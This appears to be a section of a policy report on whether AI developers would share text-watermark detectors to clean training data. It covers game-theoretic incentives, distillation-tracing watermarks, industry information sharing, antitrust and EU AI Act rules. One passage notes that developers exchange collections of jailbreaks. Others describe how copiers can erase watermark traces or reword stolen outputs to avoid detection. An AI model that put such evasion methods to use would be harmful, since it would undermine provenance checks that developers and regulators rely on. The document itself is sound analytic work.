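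The assumption that classifiers work equally well on the remaining text may be too optimistic. Muse-Glimmer is an open-weight model, so its text can escape the watermark detectors, and Pangram missed about 80% of the abstracts that Muse-Glimmer rewrote. Suppose the 40% of synthetic text from outside the agreement were equally hard to recognize, while the classifier caught 95% of the other synthetic text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text. The classifier alone would leave the corpus 13.1% synthetic. Adding every participant's detector would lower that only to 12.5%, because the detectors and the classifier would mostly catch the same documents.

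That developer would gain more by improving its classifier, which it can do for open-weight models without a rival's help. It can download a model, generate as much text as it wants and train the classifier on that text. Nakajima and Mizuno's results with Muse-Glimmer suggest that this can work very well.

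## Does a developer gain by helping its rivals?

A developer that opens its detector to rivals helps them but not itself, because it can already recognize its own text. It also takes on a higher risk of leaks and forgery and may annoy its customers. Every developer can still benefit overall if all of them share, since each gives access to one detector and receives access to several. Whether a particular developer benefits depends largely on how much of the web's synthetic text its own models generated.

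### Two developers and two detectors

Suppose that developer A's models wrote 60% of the synthetic text on the web, developer B's wrote 20%, and other models wrote the rest. Recognizing all of it would be worth 10 units of money to each developer, and recognizing part of it would be worth a proportional amount. A already gets 6 units from recognizing its own text, and B gets 2. Opening a detector to the other developer costs 3 units.

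If A and B swap detectors, B can recognize A's text, which is worth 6 to B, and A can recognize B's text, which is worth 2 to A. The table shows the net gains.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A shares | −3 | +6 | +3 |
| Only B shares | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Both share | −1 | +3 | +2 |

A swap would make the pair better off by 2, but A refuses because it would lose 1 while B gained 3. B could change A's mind by paying it, and any payment between 1 and 3 would leave neither of them worse off.

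The pair would do better still if B kept its detector closed and bought access to A's for between 3 and 6, because opening B's detector costs B 3 and is worth only 2 to A.

Developers of equal size could swap detectors without payment. If A and B had each written 40% of the synthetic text, each would gain 4 and lose 3. A third developer could also help. If C's models wrote the remaining 20% in the original example and all three shared, A would receive detectors worth 4 and come out 1 ahead. This assumes that a developer loses no more by opening its detector to two rivals than to one, which may be wrong because each new recipient could leak it.

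These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate the benefit, because a developer with a classifier already recognizes some of its rivals' text. If B's classifier caught half of A's text, A's detector would add only 3, and no price could leave both of them better off. If the classifier caught 72%, as Pangram's free one did in an English benchmark, a sale could benefit both only if opening the detector cost A less than about 1.7.

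### Repeated exchanges and the power to exclude

Two equal developers would each gain 1 from swapping detectors, but one that took its rival's detector and kept its own closed would gain 4, and the rival would lose 3. If they could swap only once, with no enforceable contract, each would do better to withhold its detector, whatever the other did. So neither would share, although both would be better off if they did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

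In practice, developers would deal with one another for years, because they keep releasing models and can change their keys. Suppose the two equal developers share every year, and each stops for good if the other cheats. Cheating gains a developer an extra 3 in the first year but loses it 1 in every later year, so it is a net loss if the arrangement would otherwise last more than three years beyond the first. If the victim notices within a month, cheating is a net loss even if the arrangement would last only a few more months. Noticing should be easy, because a developer can buy a few thousand texts from its rival's model and check that the detector flags as many as the rival promised.

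The threat to stop sharing works only if a developer can withdraw what it has shared. A developer that runs the detector on its own machines and answers queries can cut off a rival at once, but one that has handed over its key can withhold only later keys. Shared keys are best for scanning a corpus, but they give their owner the least leverage over a rival that cheats.

A developer that opens its detector to everyone cannot withhold it from rivals that keep theirs closed. In the first example, B would gain 6 from A's public detector whether or not it opened its own, and would lose 3 by opening its own. Each developer would therefore prefer to keep its own detector closed while the others open theirs, which is one argument for legally requiring public access.

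A strict exchange would also shut out the companies that need the detectors most. A new company whose models have written almost nothing on the web would gain 8 from A's and B's detectors, but it has nothing to trade except money.

### Customers who would rather not be recognized

Developers can share watermark detectors only if they watermark their text, and OpenAI hesitated for years to do so. It had a prototype by November 2022 but did not announce a watermark for ChatGPT's text until October 2026. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal described the internal debate, using company documents and unnamed sources. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder (2024), OpenAI had been discussing the tool for about two years, and it had been ready for release for about one.

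The documents included two surveys from April 2023, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) quoted from the Journal's article. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the other survey, 69% of ChatGPT users expected detection technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

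OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. It explained in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it had put images, audio and video first because people widely considered them riskier. TechSpot, another technology site, reported OpenAI's concern that a watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to write in English as a second language. A spokesperson also mentioned the "likely impact on the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI". TechSpot thought the 30% figure was probably the main reason.

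People don't always do what they tell a survey, and using ChatGPT less is not the same as leaving it. The survey question also asked about a market in which a rival had no watermark. If every large chatbot marked its text, unhappy customers would have fewer places to go. A letter in The Batch, an AI newsletter, similarly argued that financial incentives in a competitive market work against watermarking. EU law weakens those incentives by giving every provider in its market the same duty. They remain outside the EU, where ChatGPT's text is unmarked by default. OpenAI says its rollout is cautious partly because views about the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarks are still developing.

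Anthropic's decision to mark Claude's text worldwide tested how customers react. Within days of the announcement in August 2026, *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* (Shah, 2026) reported that some users were leaving, and *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (Ubergizmo, 2026) called the wave of cancellations "noticeable". These reports show that some customers were angry, but they are weak evidence of how many left, because people who cancel in protest are much more likely to announce it than people who stay.

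Some of the anger was about quality. The technology writer John Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argued that a writing tool should not sacrifice "an iota" of clarity or meaning to hide clues about a text's origin. Anthropic replied to such complaints that its internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code sets a threshold of 200 tokens.

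Gruber's standard is so strict that no result averaged over many users could meet it. But the published evidence on SynthID-Text suggests that few readers would notice any loss in ordinary prose.

Business customers have a different worry. Axios pointed out that a press release could carry an AI mark even if a communications team wrote it and used Claude only to tidy or translate it. The risk is real for translations but small for light proofreading. The customer could lose readers because of the mark. Uuk's newsletter also cites Walter Pasquarelli, a University of Cambridge researcher, who points to evidence that engagement with media falls significantly once people know that AI made it.

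A watermark matters more to these customers when more people can read it, so sharing detectors could increase the losses that watermarking causes. In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) note that AI providers have little motive to produce evidence that their tools helped write text that customers publish elsewhere. As one way to reduce the conflict, they propose using watermarks to measure how much synthetic content a platform holds, much as health officials test wastewater instead of individual patients. They expect companies to resist this less than rules that label individual texts.

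Filtering a corpus resembles the wastewater test because nobody needs to know who published a page. A developer could therefore tell its customers that rivals will use the detector only for filtering, but customers would have to trust the rivals not to test a press release. Some customers might object to the filtering itself. Companies publish web pages partly so that chatbots will know about their products, and if Claude helped write those pages, a shared filter could remove them from every other chatbot's training data.

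Customer reactions could also reduce the amount of marked text. Anthropic says it will continue to evaluate alternatives to marking Claude's text worldwide. If it found a way to mark text only in the EU, a shared detector would recognize much less of Claude's writing.

### Traces of a watermark in another model

A developer may want a watermark even if customers dislike it and no law requires it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up faint traces of the watermark. A developer can look for these traces in a rival's model to find out whether the rival trained it on the developer's model's outputs to copy that model's abilities, a practice called distillation.

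Suppose "grey" is on the green list after "cold and". Watermarked text will contain "cold and grey" a little more often than ordinary text, and a model trained on enough of it becomes a little more likely to write "grey" there. Each word sequence has its own green list, so the trace appears only after sequences that were common in the training text. An ordinary watermark test on that model's output usually misses the trace, because most of the tokens don't carry it.

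The researchers had Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They fine-tuned an older Meta model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs, then tested it for traces of the watermark. When they had access to the model's parameters, they gave it other watermarked text and counted how often the next token it predicted was green. They found strong evidence of the watermark when just 5% of the fine-tuning text was marked. A model that hadn't been trained on watermarked text would produce a result that strong less than once in 100,000 tests.

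They also tested the model as an outsider would, by asking it questions and scoring about 600,000 tokens of its answers. They counted only tokens that followed sequences common in the first model's writing. This test needed about 10% marked text to give equally strong evidence.

The trace is much weaker if the watermark depends on more of the preceding words, because each longer sequence appears less often in training. SynthID-Text, the basis for Claude's watermark, uses four preceding tokens. In a comparison that used only marked training text, a green list based on one preceding token left an unmistakable trace, while one based on four typically gave a result that chance alone would produce about once in 25 tests.

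Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, designed a more sensitive test that needs only the suspect model's answers:

1. The developer asks the suspect model a set of questions, for example about math.
2. It has its own model answer similar questions with the real key, then again with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used in public.
3. For each set of answers, it calculates how the parameters of a small, neutral model would have to change to make those answers more likely. It then removes the kinds of change that unmarked models' answers also produce.
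4. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. The real key would come first by chance only once in 1,000 tests.

The team trained 1,200 models on watermarked math solutions from a DeepSeek model. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the new test caught 79% of the copies when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the earlier test. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, the new test caught 45% and the earlier test caught 1.3%. In a smaller experiment with SynthID-Text's method and three preceding tokens, the new test caught 78%.

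A copier can still escape detection. Training the copies further on ordinary reasoning text reduced detection to chance and slightly improved their math scores. The test also found almost nothing when models had copied math solutions but the researchers asked them about programming or everyday subjects. With a three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples were marked.

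That last limit should protect developers who pick up a rival's text by accident, since a web crawl is unlikely to contain so much marked text from one company. However, these experiments all concern fine-tuning, and training a large model from scratch on the web might leave different traces. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, which applies the idea to models trained on test questions, notes that the strength of the trace also depends on the model's size and training method. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark can pass even to a model that has learned only from another model's scores, without seeing any of that model's text.

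A watermark gives evidence of copying but doesn't prevent it. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's text watermark, reports an experiment in which a small model was fine-tuned on a larger one's math solutions. The small model's share of correct answers rose from 64.5% to 75.2% with solutions marked by SynthID-Text's method, and to 75.5% with unmarked ones. The uses the paper lists for a watermark include catching unauthorized distillation and keeping a model's own output out of its training data. A developer can do both without anyone else's help.

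### Why evidence of copying favors secret keys

The same private benefit makes a developer less willing to share its key. Every test for traces needs the key, and a rival that had it could test its own model before release and keep training until the traces disappeared. Sharing the key would also weaken it as evidence, because the rival could argue that someone else with the key had forged the marked text in its training data.

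Sharing a detector might, however, strengthen a developer's later accusation that a rival distilled its models. The accused company can reply that it picked up the text from the web, as DeepSeek did when it explained how answers from OpenAI's models had reached its training data. That reply is less convincing if the company had a working filter for that text.

The two-key watermark described earlier could provide both benefits if the developer gave rivals one key for filtering and kept the other secret to check for copying. If a rival reworded stolen answers until the shared key no longer matched, much of the watermark tied to the secret key might remain. But both the filter and the test for copying would be weaker than with a single key. Developers already cooperate against distillation in other ways, which they may prefer to sharing keys.

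### Whether developers want their rivals' data to be clean

The example has so far assumed that A doesn't care how good B's models are, but in a competitive market A may lose customers when B's models improve. If 24% of a crawl is synthetic, A can reduce that to 11% by removing its own text, while B can reduce it only to 20% by doing the same. The developer with the most popular model has a cleaner corpus than its rivals as long as nobody shares. If both shared their detection tools, each could reach 6%, and A would lose its advantage.

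Losing business to B would raise the lowest price A could accept for its detector. B gains 6 from the detector, and opening it costs A 3. If A also lost business worth half of B's gain, its total cost would be 6, and no sale could benefit both of them. If A expected to lose even more, it would rather leave B's corpus contaminated than sell at any price B would pay.

The advantage is probably small, though. B can remove much of A's text with a classifier, and the evidence on model collapse suggests that moderate contamination does limited harm. If A has several competitors, the others would also benefit from B's difficulties, but only A would lose whatever B would have paid.

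Developer A could even harm itself by withholding its detector from developer B. B's models also write text for the web, and without B's detector, A trains on some of it. If contaminated data made B's models more repetitive or less accurate, some of their worse text would end up in A's next training corpus.

It is also unclear whether A's text makes B's models worse. If rivals' models learn something from a leading model's text, as DeepSeek's researchers thought possible, A has a reason to give rivals a detector so that they can filter its text out. But B could instead use the detector to find A's high-quality answers on the public web and keep them for distillation, without opening an account that A could close.

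No developer is publicly known to have kept a detector private to spoil its rivals' training data, but a developer with that motive would be unlikely to announce it.

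## What have competing developers already agreed to share?

AI developers already share some watermarking technology and some information about security threats, though they have reasons to keep their text detectors from rivals. These arrangements weren't meant for cleaning training data, but they are the best evidence of what competitors will share and on what terms.

### Google's watermark without Google's key

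In October 2024, Google DeepMind released the code for SynthID-Text, the watermark in Gemini's text. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* quotes Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, as saying that other developers could build the tool into their own systems "and introduce their own private key".

Google gave up little by sharing its watermarking code. The code doesn't reveal Gemini's key, and each developer that adopts the method makes watermarks more normal in chatbots. Anthropic presumably saved some research by basing Claude's watermark on Google's method, but the two companies still can't read each other's watermarks.

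Google has gone further with other media. Its SynthID partners are OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA, the speech company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao. OpenAI was using SynthID only for images in May 2026, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, but has since added audio. InfoQ (2026) reports that NVIDIA will use it in its Cosmos models, which generate video of simulated physical scenes. ElevenLabs probably uses it for speech. It is unclear what Apple and Kakao mark with it. None of the five has announced using it for text.

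It is also unclear who holds the keys to the partners' watermarks. Google may run the system for everyone, or each partner may have its own key, as with SynthID-Text. EBU Spotlight notes that anyone can upload an image or video to Gemini and ask whether AI made it, and that OpenAI has a similar tool. Two companies could run separate tools with either the same key or different ones, so these public detectors don't settle the question.

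The partners had a practical reason to accept a rival's technology. EU law was about to require them to mark their output. The law firm Bristows points out in *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that providers may use another company's marking and detection tools.

Text watermarking is harder to share this way. As Axios explains, an image watermark changes a finished picture, while SynthID-Text works as the model writes. A company can use Google's software to watermark its pictures without changing its own model, but it can't do the same with text. The SynthID partnerships are therefore weak evidence that the same companies would share a text detector.

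### Information about distillation

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. The Forum uses this term for covertly copying a model, often in breach of the developer's terms of use. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safety measures.

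This cooperation seems narrower than Bloomberg's headline suggests. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, who said that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share, especially about distillation.

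The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share other security information, including weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have since exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

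Just Security cites a think tank's list of useful clues to distillation, including account details, network origins and hashed prompts. By comparing hashes of prompts from suspicious accounts, two developers can tell whether they received the same questions without showing each other the questions.

Members can accept this because they face the same attackers, and a warning about an attacker does little to improve a rival's product. The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as testing models and improving safeguards, all for safety or security.

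A detector for cleaning training data would probably fail that test, because its main purpose is to make models better. It might qualify for narrower uses, since the agreement covers data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. A developer that found thousands of suspicious pages about one drug could ask the other members whether their models had written them, but it could not use the answers to improve its general web filter.

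The Forum has only six members, and Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and smaller companies are not among them. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading developers.

### Hashes of terrorist content

Social media companies have an older arrangement that works more like a shared filter. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a common database of hashes for terrorist images and videos. In 2017 they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database.

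When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add a fingerprint of it to the database. Other members compare the fingerprint with what their own users upload, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. The companies don't have to exchange the video itself. After a gunman livestreamed the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, members added fingerprints for more than 800 visually distinct versions of the footage.

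Sharing fingerprints of terrorist videos posed little risk to the companies, since they weren't competing to host the videos and a fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the company that supplied it. Governments were also pressing all of them to act.

But the database has had serious governance problems. Outsiders can't inspect its contents, so a person whose post is removed may never learn that another company's decision caused it. Human rights groups have warned that such systems can erase news reports and evidence of war crimes. The early criteria relied heavily on a United Nations sanctions list, which includes many Islamist groups but few white supremacists. GIFCT became an independent organization after the Christchurch attack and later widened its criteria, but the founding companies kept permanent seats on its board. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called such arrangements "content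 cartels".

Fingerprints work for terrorist videos because people upload the same ones repeatedly. A language model writes something different each time, so developers would need to share detectors or their results. Sharing these would raise the same governance problems. If one developer's detector wrongly flagged a small newspaper, every developer that used the shared results might drop the newspaper from its training data, and the editor would have no way of knowing. That is less harmful than deleting the newspaper's posts, but it is a reason for outside audits and a way to appeal.

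### Three arrangements for training data

Shumailov and colleagues called for developers to share information about where text comes from, but they did not design a system for doing it. At least three systems would suit training data:

- **Bulk queries under contract.** A developer tests a rival's documents with its own detector, in large batches and for an agreed fee.
- **Public labels.** A neutral body publishes a list of pages in each common web crawl that developers' detectors have flagged.
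- **Keys in escrow.** An independent body holds every developer's key and runs the tests. Escrow means that a third party keeps something valuable and releases or uses it only on agreed terms.

| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | Who sees private training data | Closest existing proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk queries | Each developer | The rival running the detector | Milis and colleagues' licenses for trusted partners |
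| Public labels | Each developer | Nobody | Srinivasan's trusted organization; the EU code's shared detector |
| Keys in escrow | Each developer and the escrow body | The escrow body | The EU code's shared detector |

All these proposals are mainly about checking where particular texts came from. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for using any of the three arrangements to clean training data.

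Testing all the usable pages in an average web crawl through bulk queries would cost about $22 in computing, at the speed and price assumed earlier for a simple watermark detector. This estimate assumes that pages average 500 tokens, which gives a total of about 800 billion tokens, or roughly 3.2 terabytes of text. To reduce the security risks, a contract could let a rival submit ordinary web pages but forbid the long series of nearly identical texts that an attacker would use. The commercial model is familiar, since Google already lets organizations register for early access to an interface that checks images, according to InfoQ.

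A developer that didn't want a rival to see which pages it had selected could ask for results on the entire public crawl. But if ten developers want the same crawl tested, testing it separately for each would be wasteful, which is the main argument for public labels.

A neutral body could produce the labels without anyone's key if each developer ran its own detector on the crawl and submitted a list of flagged pages for the body to combine. With an eight-byte identifier and a one-byte score for each page, the list for a whole crawl would be about 14 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. To catch a developer that left out its own text, the body could secretly buy text from that developer's model, mix it into the crawl and check whether the developer flagged it.

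Publishing the labels could embarrass people, since a combined false positive rate of 1% would mark about 12 million human-written pages as synthetic. Lowering the rate to 0.01% would reduce that to about 120,000 but miss more synthetic text. The body could also give the labels only to developers that agreed not to publish them. Either way, the labels would cover only the public crawl. They would help with text that developers crawl themselves or license, such as books and news archives, only where it contained copies of pages in the public crawl.

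Escrow would work for private collections too, because a developer could take its documents to the body that held the keys. It would also be safer than developers sharing their keys with one another. In the earlier example, a key held by ten companies had about an 18% chance of leaking in a given year. If only its owner and the escrow body held it, the chance would be about 4%. But a thief who broke into the escrow body could take all ten keys at once.

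Developers could reduce that danger by depositing only keys they no longer use. Nobody could then use a stolen key to forge a current watermark, and old watermarks would stay readable even if the company that made them closed. This system would need Phan and colleagues' dated record of keys.

PPC Land (2026) suggests that Google's SynthID partnerships could lead to the shared detector the EU code allows, as long as the detector treated participants neutrally and was open to smaller companies. Such a detector could be a starting point for public labels or escrow, but it would first have to cover text.

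### When competition law allows rivals to cooperate

US antitrust law automatically forbids some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. Courts judge most other cooperation by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

Sharing detectors has a fairly good case under the rule of reason. It could improve every participant's models without requiring developers to agree on prices or output. A joint slowdown of AI development is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of antitrust experts, one expert argued that a Supreme Court precedent may prevent courts from excusing harm to competition on the grounds that an agreement makes people safer. That is a problem for a slowdown, but the main benefit of cleaner training data is a better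 product, which counts in an agreement's favor under the rule of reason.

A detector agreement could still break the law if large developers used it to shut out smaller ones. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join a standards association and vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied, even though the association was private and the makers had followed its rules. A group of five AI developers that refused to sell a startup access to its labels might face a similar claim, particularly if the startup could not build a competitive model without them.

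The results could also be sensitive. If labels named the model that wrote each page, Google's sales staff could sort the labels by website and find companies that use Claude. Labels that only marked a page as synthetic would avoid this. Each developer should decide for itself what to do with flagged pages, because an agreement to delete all text from a particular company's models could look like a boycott. Each should also set any fees for its detector independently.

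EU law has a similar structure. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, but allows exceptions for those that bring technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. These agreements must restrict competition no more than necessary and must not eliminate it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a technical standard normally causes no problem if any competitor can help develop it through an open process, nobody has to adopt it, and access is available on fair and equal terms. Under the same guidelines, exchanging recent information about individual companies is riskier than exchanging old or combined figures. Combined labels from a body that anyone could join would fit these rules better than private exchanges among the largest developers.

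American companies have less official guidance than European ones. According to the FTC, it and the Justice Department, which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Those guidelines had defined "safety zones" for cooperation with little antitrust risk, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In early 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, including on information and data sharing.

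Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for a special exemption. In 2014, federal agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats, and the next year Congress wrote a similar protection into law. Just Security argues that the law was necessary because the agencies' statement did not prevent private lawsuits.

A bill introduced in July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would do the same for AI. It lists six kinds of risk, including distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security. Companies could share information and software to deal with those risks, but only an insubstantial part of their activity could serve another purpose. They would also need internal controls on other uses of what they received. Anthropic could probably give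 OpenAI a detector to help trace a Chinese company's distillation. If OpenAI also used it to clean a training corpus, it would lose the bill's protection for that use.

A wider antitrust exemption has poor political prospects. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. AI companies then asked for a much broader one so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Companies also face private lawsuits, including one filed on behalf of paying customers and described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The lawsuit doesn't prove that such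 an agreement existed, but it gives company lawyers another reason for caution.

Developers probably don't need an antitrust exemption to share detectors. Most experts in the Chamber's survey opposed an exemption even for safety work, though many wanted official guidance, and one expert suggested using a standards organization. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests.

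Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Just Security considers this too slow for urgent security threats because an answer often takes months. That delay would matter much less for a system that developers expected to use for years.

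## What does the law make developers share?

EU law already requires developers to let other people recognize their models' text. Lawmakers wrote the rules to help readers, journalists and regulators, so the rules are much less useful to a rival developer that wants to filter synthetic text out of its training data.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make sure that others can detect them as AI-generated. Providers are organizations that offer AI systems under their own name. Their marking and detection methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The law also covers providers outside the EU if they offer their systems in the EU.

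The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider must both mark AI output and give people a way to detect the marks. A watermark that only its developer could check would therefore not comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

The EU code is more detailed, and signing it is voluntary. Providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they obey Article 50(2), and authorities may ask them for more information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. Providers that do sign must accept the whole section for providers. Measures that signatories "will" take are mandatory, while those they "may" take or are "encouraged" to take are optional. The law firm Reed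 Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU governments, judged the code adequate in July 2026. Signatories can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof.

Three dates matter:

- **August 2, 2026:** Article 50(2) began to apply to new AI systems.
- **December 2, 2026:** the transition period ended for systems that were already on the market.
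- **February 2, 2027:** signatories' watermark detectors must be interoperable.

The law sets the first two dates, but only the code sets the third. A signatory can withdraw from the code by sending a letter, and the February deadline would then no longer apply to it. The law would still require it to make its methods interoperable as far as technically feasible.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under the AI Act, any person or company can complain to the national authorities that enforce the rules. A rival could therefore report a developer that offered no detector, but the complaint would not give the rival a right to use one.

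### Text that nobody has to mark

The code requires watermarks only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Its drafters considered this the shortest length at which current methods have even basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. The threshold applies to each model output, not to the finished web page. If a shop asks a chatbot for thirty 100-token product descriptions in separate requests, the resulting page has 3,000 tokens of synthetic text and no required watermark.

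The European Commission also excludes source code, and sometimes the comments inside it. Another exception covers edits that don't substantially change a text, such as grammar corrections. The Commission counts AI translation as this kind of edit, but not summaries or rewrites that change the style and meaning. So if one company's model writes a watermarked article in English and another company's model translates it into twenty languages, none of the translations has to be marked. Anthropic watermarks Claude's translations anyway.

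Open-weight models are a larger gap. The legal publication Conventus Law notes that Article 50 applies to AI systems, while a separate article of the Act covers the underlying models. A company that runs a chatbot on an open-weight model must mark the chatbot's text, even if the software is free. A developer that only publishes the model's parameters may not have to, although the code encourages it to build a watermark into the model.

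Text that was already public before August 2, 2026 doesn't need a mark either.

### Could a rival use these rights to scan a corpus?

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires signatories to offer a detector to people who may see their models' output. In principle, that includes a Google employee who wonders whether Claude wrote a web page, though the employee may not have access because the code has a special exception for text. The requirement doesn't cover a program checking a billion pages, because a program is not a person exposed to content.

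A signatory may restrict its watermark detector for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, on the grounds that the results are less reliable and could mislead the public. The restriction must end once better methods become standard, but the code sets no date.

The experts include regulators, the police, media organizations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational and research organizations, civil society groups, and trusted flaggers, which are organizations that EU governments have approved to report illegal content online. The list does not include AI developers. Signatories must give the experts free access with no limit on the number of requests.

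Some developers might still qualify as research organizations. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3, is a nonprofit research institute, and universities also train language models. If the institute qualified, it could ask to check an entire web crawl, while a commercial developer with the same corpus could not. The code doesn't specify whether cleaning training data is a legitimate need.

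Google, Microsoft and Meta could argue for access on different grounds, because they run search engines or online platforms as well as language models, and the European Commission lists search engines and platforms among those that Article 50(2) is meant to benefit. But the Commission lists them because they help people learn where content came from. Using that access to train a competing model would be hard to justify on the same grounds, and the code doesn't guarantee search engines or platforms unlimited requests.

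The code sets no minimum number of queries for ordinary users, so rate limits would stop most other scans. A limit of 10,000 texts a day would be generous for a small publisher, but at that rate a developer would need about 435 years to check the 1.59 billion usable pages in an average crawl. Even at a million texts a day, the check would take more than four years.

The code requires detectors to be free, so developers generally can't charge for large scans as a way around the limits. The only exception is that signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests to a detector that is expensive to run. A large developer that wanted to sell scans to rivals would probably have to offer them as a separate service.

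Other rules would help a rival that did get access. The ban on keeping submitted text would protect the rival's choice of training data, although the detector's owner may briefly keep traffic logs for security, which could show how many documents the rival had checked and when. Users can also ask for a signed copy of each result, with a hash of the text and the time of the test. A neutral body could use these copies to prove that its labels came from the developer's own detector.

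The code also requires a signatory that replaces its detector to make sure the new one can read text watermarked for the old one. A signatory that shuts down or stops offering a detector must give the tool to the authorities. This resembles the key escrow described earlier, except that the authorities would hold the tool for their own investigations and have no duty to run it for AI developers.

### A detector that anyone could run

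The code lets signatories choose between publishing a specification for their detectors that anyone can implement, releasing downloadable software, and running an online service. A rival would benefit most from a published specification. With either the specification or the software, it could check its whole corpus privately on its own machines, without query limits.

For an ordinary watermark, however, the specification would be useless without the key, and publishing the key would make forgery much easier. A signatory could publish one of two keys, as Milis and colleagues propose, or use a watermark based on digital signatures. Both options have technical drawbacks, and the code doesn't require either.

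The European Commission goes further than the code on this point. Under its guidelines, providers must use publicly available, industry-standard detectors that any third party can implement, ideally on its own device or on an isolated network. A data center that holds a training corpus would fit that description well. Providers may use their own detectors until suitable standards exist. The Commission wants this exception to be temporary but sets no deadline, and its guidelines are not binding.

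The February deadline will not give rivals this kind of access. Interoperability makes it easier to check several developers' watermarks, but it doesn't change who may check them. Signatories could connect all their text detectors through one interface and still let only verified experts use it. A shared detector would be more promising, because any signatory must be able to join the group that runs it, but membership might not include the right to scan billions of pages.

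### Claude's detector as a test case

Anthropic chose the online service. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it would soon offer a detector for Claude's text, and by December it had opened the private preview described earlier. Organizations apply to join the preview through a form.

Suppose the French developer Mistral wanted to remove Claude's writing from a web crawl. Its data team would not fit any of the groups of outsiders that Anthropic lists. If Mistral were a Claude customer, it might be allowed to check its own Claude output, but not other people's web pages.

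This restriction appears to be legal, because the code allows it. A university researcher would have a much better chance than Mistral, because the code would require Anthropic to let the researcher test as many texts as the research required, perhaps including a whole crawl. Anthropic's terms would determine whether the researcher could publish the results or give them to Mistral, since the code allows "appropriate access controls and safeguards".

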